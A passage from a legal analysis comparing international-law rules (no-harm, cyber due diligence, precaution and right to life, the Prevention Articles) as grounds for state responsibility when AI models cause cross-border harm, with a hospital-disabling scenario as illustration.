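| No-harm rule | A foreseeable risk of significant harm | Some public control, in no fixed form | Warning of known danger; other notice without a fixed timetable | How far it extends beyond environmental harm |
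| Cyber due diligence | Harmful operations that the state knows about, or perhaps should know about | Not required | No fixed procedure | Whether it is binding; whether it covers a model acting alone |
| Precaution and the right to life | A foreseeable threat to life | Regulation that may include licensing | General cooperation, without a timetable | Whether precaution applies generally; duties to people abroad |

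Only the Prevention Articles specify both prior authorization and a timetable for notice. A government drafting an AI law could copy these rules even if international law did not require it to. They would be less useful in a legal dispute, because customary law probably does not include either rule in full.

An affected state can rely on several rules at once. If a model disabled a hospital, the state could invoke the Articles over the failure to assess the risk, and the no-harm rule in case the court held that software was not a physical cause. The hospital's patients might have a separate claim under human rights law. Cyber due diligence would be more promising than the Articles for a data theft with no physical effects, at least against a government that accepts it as binding.
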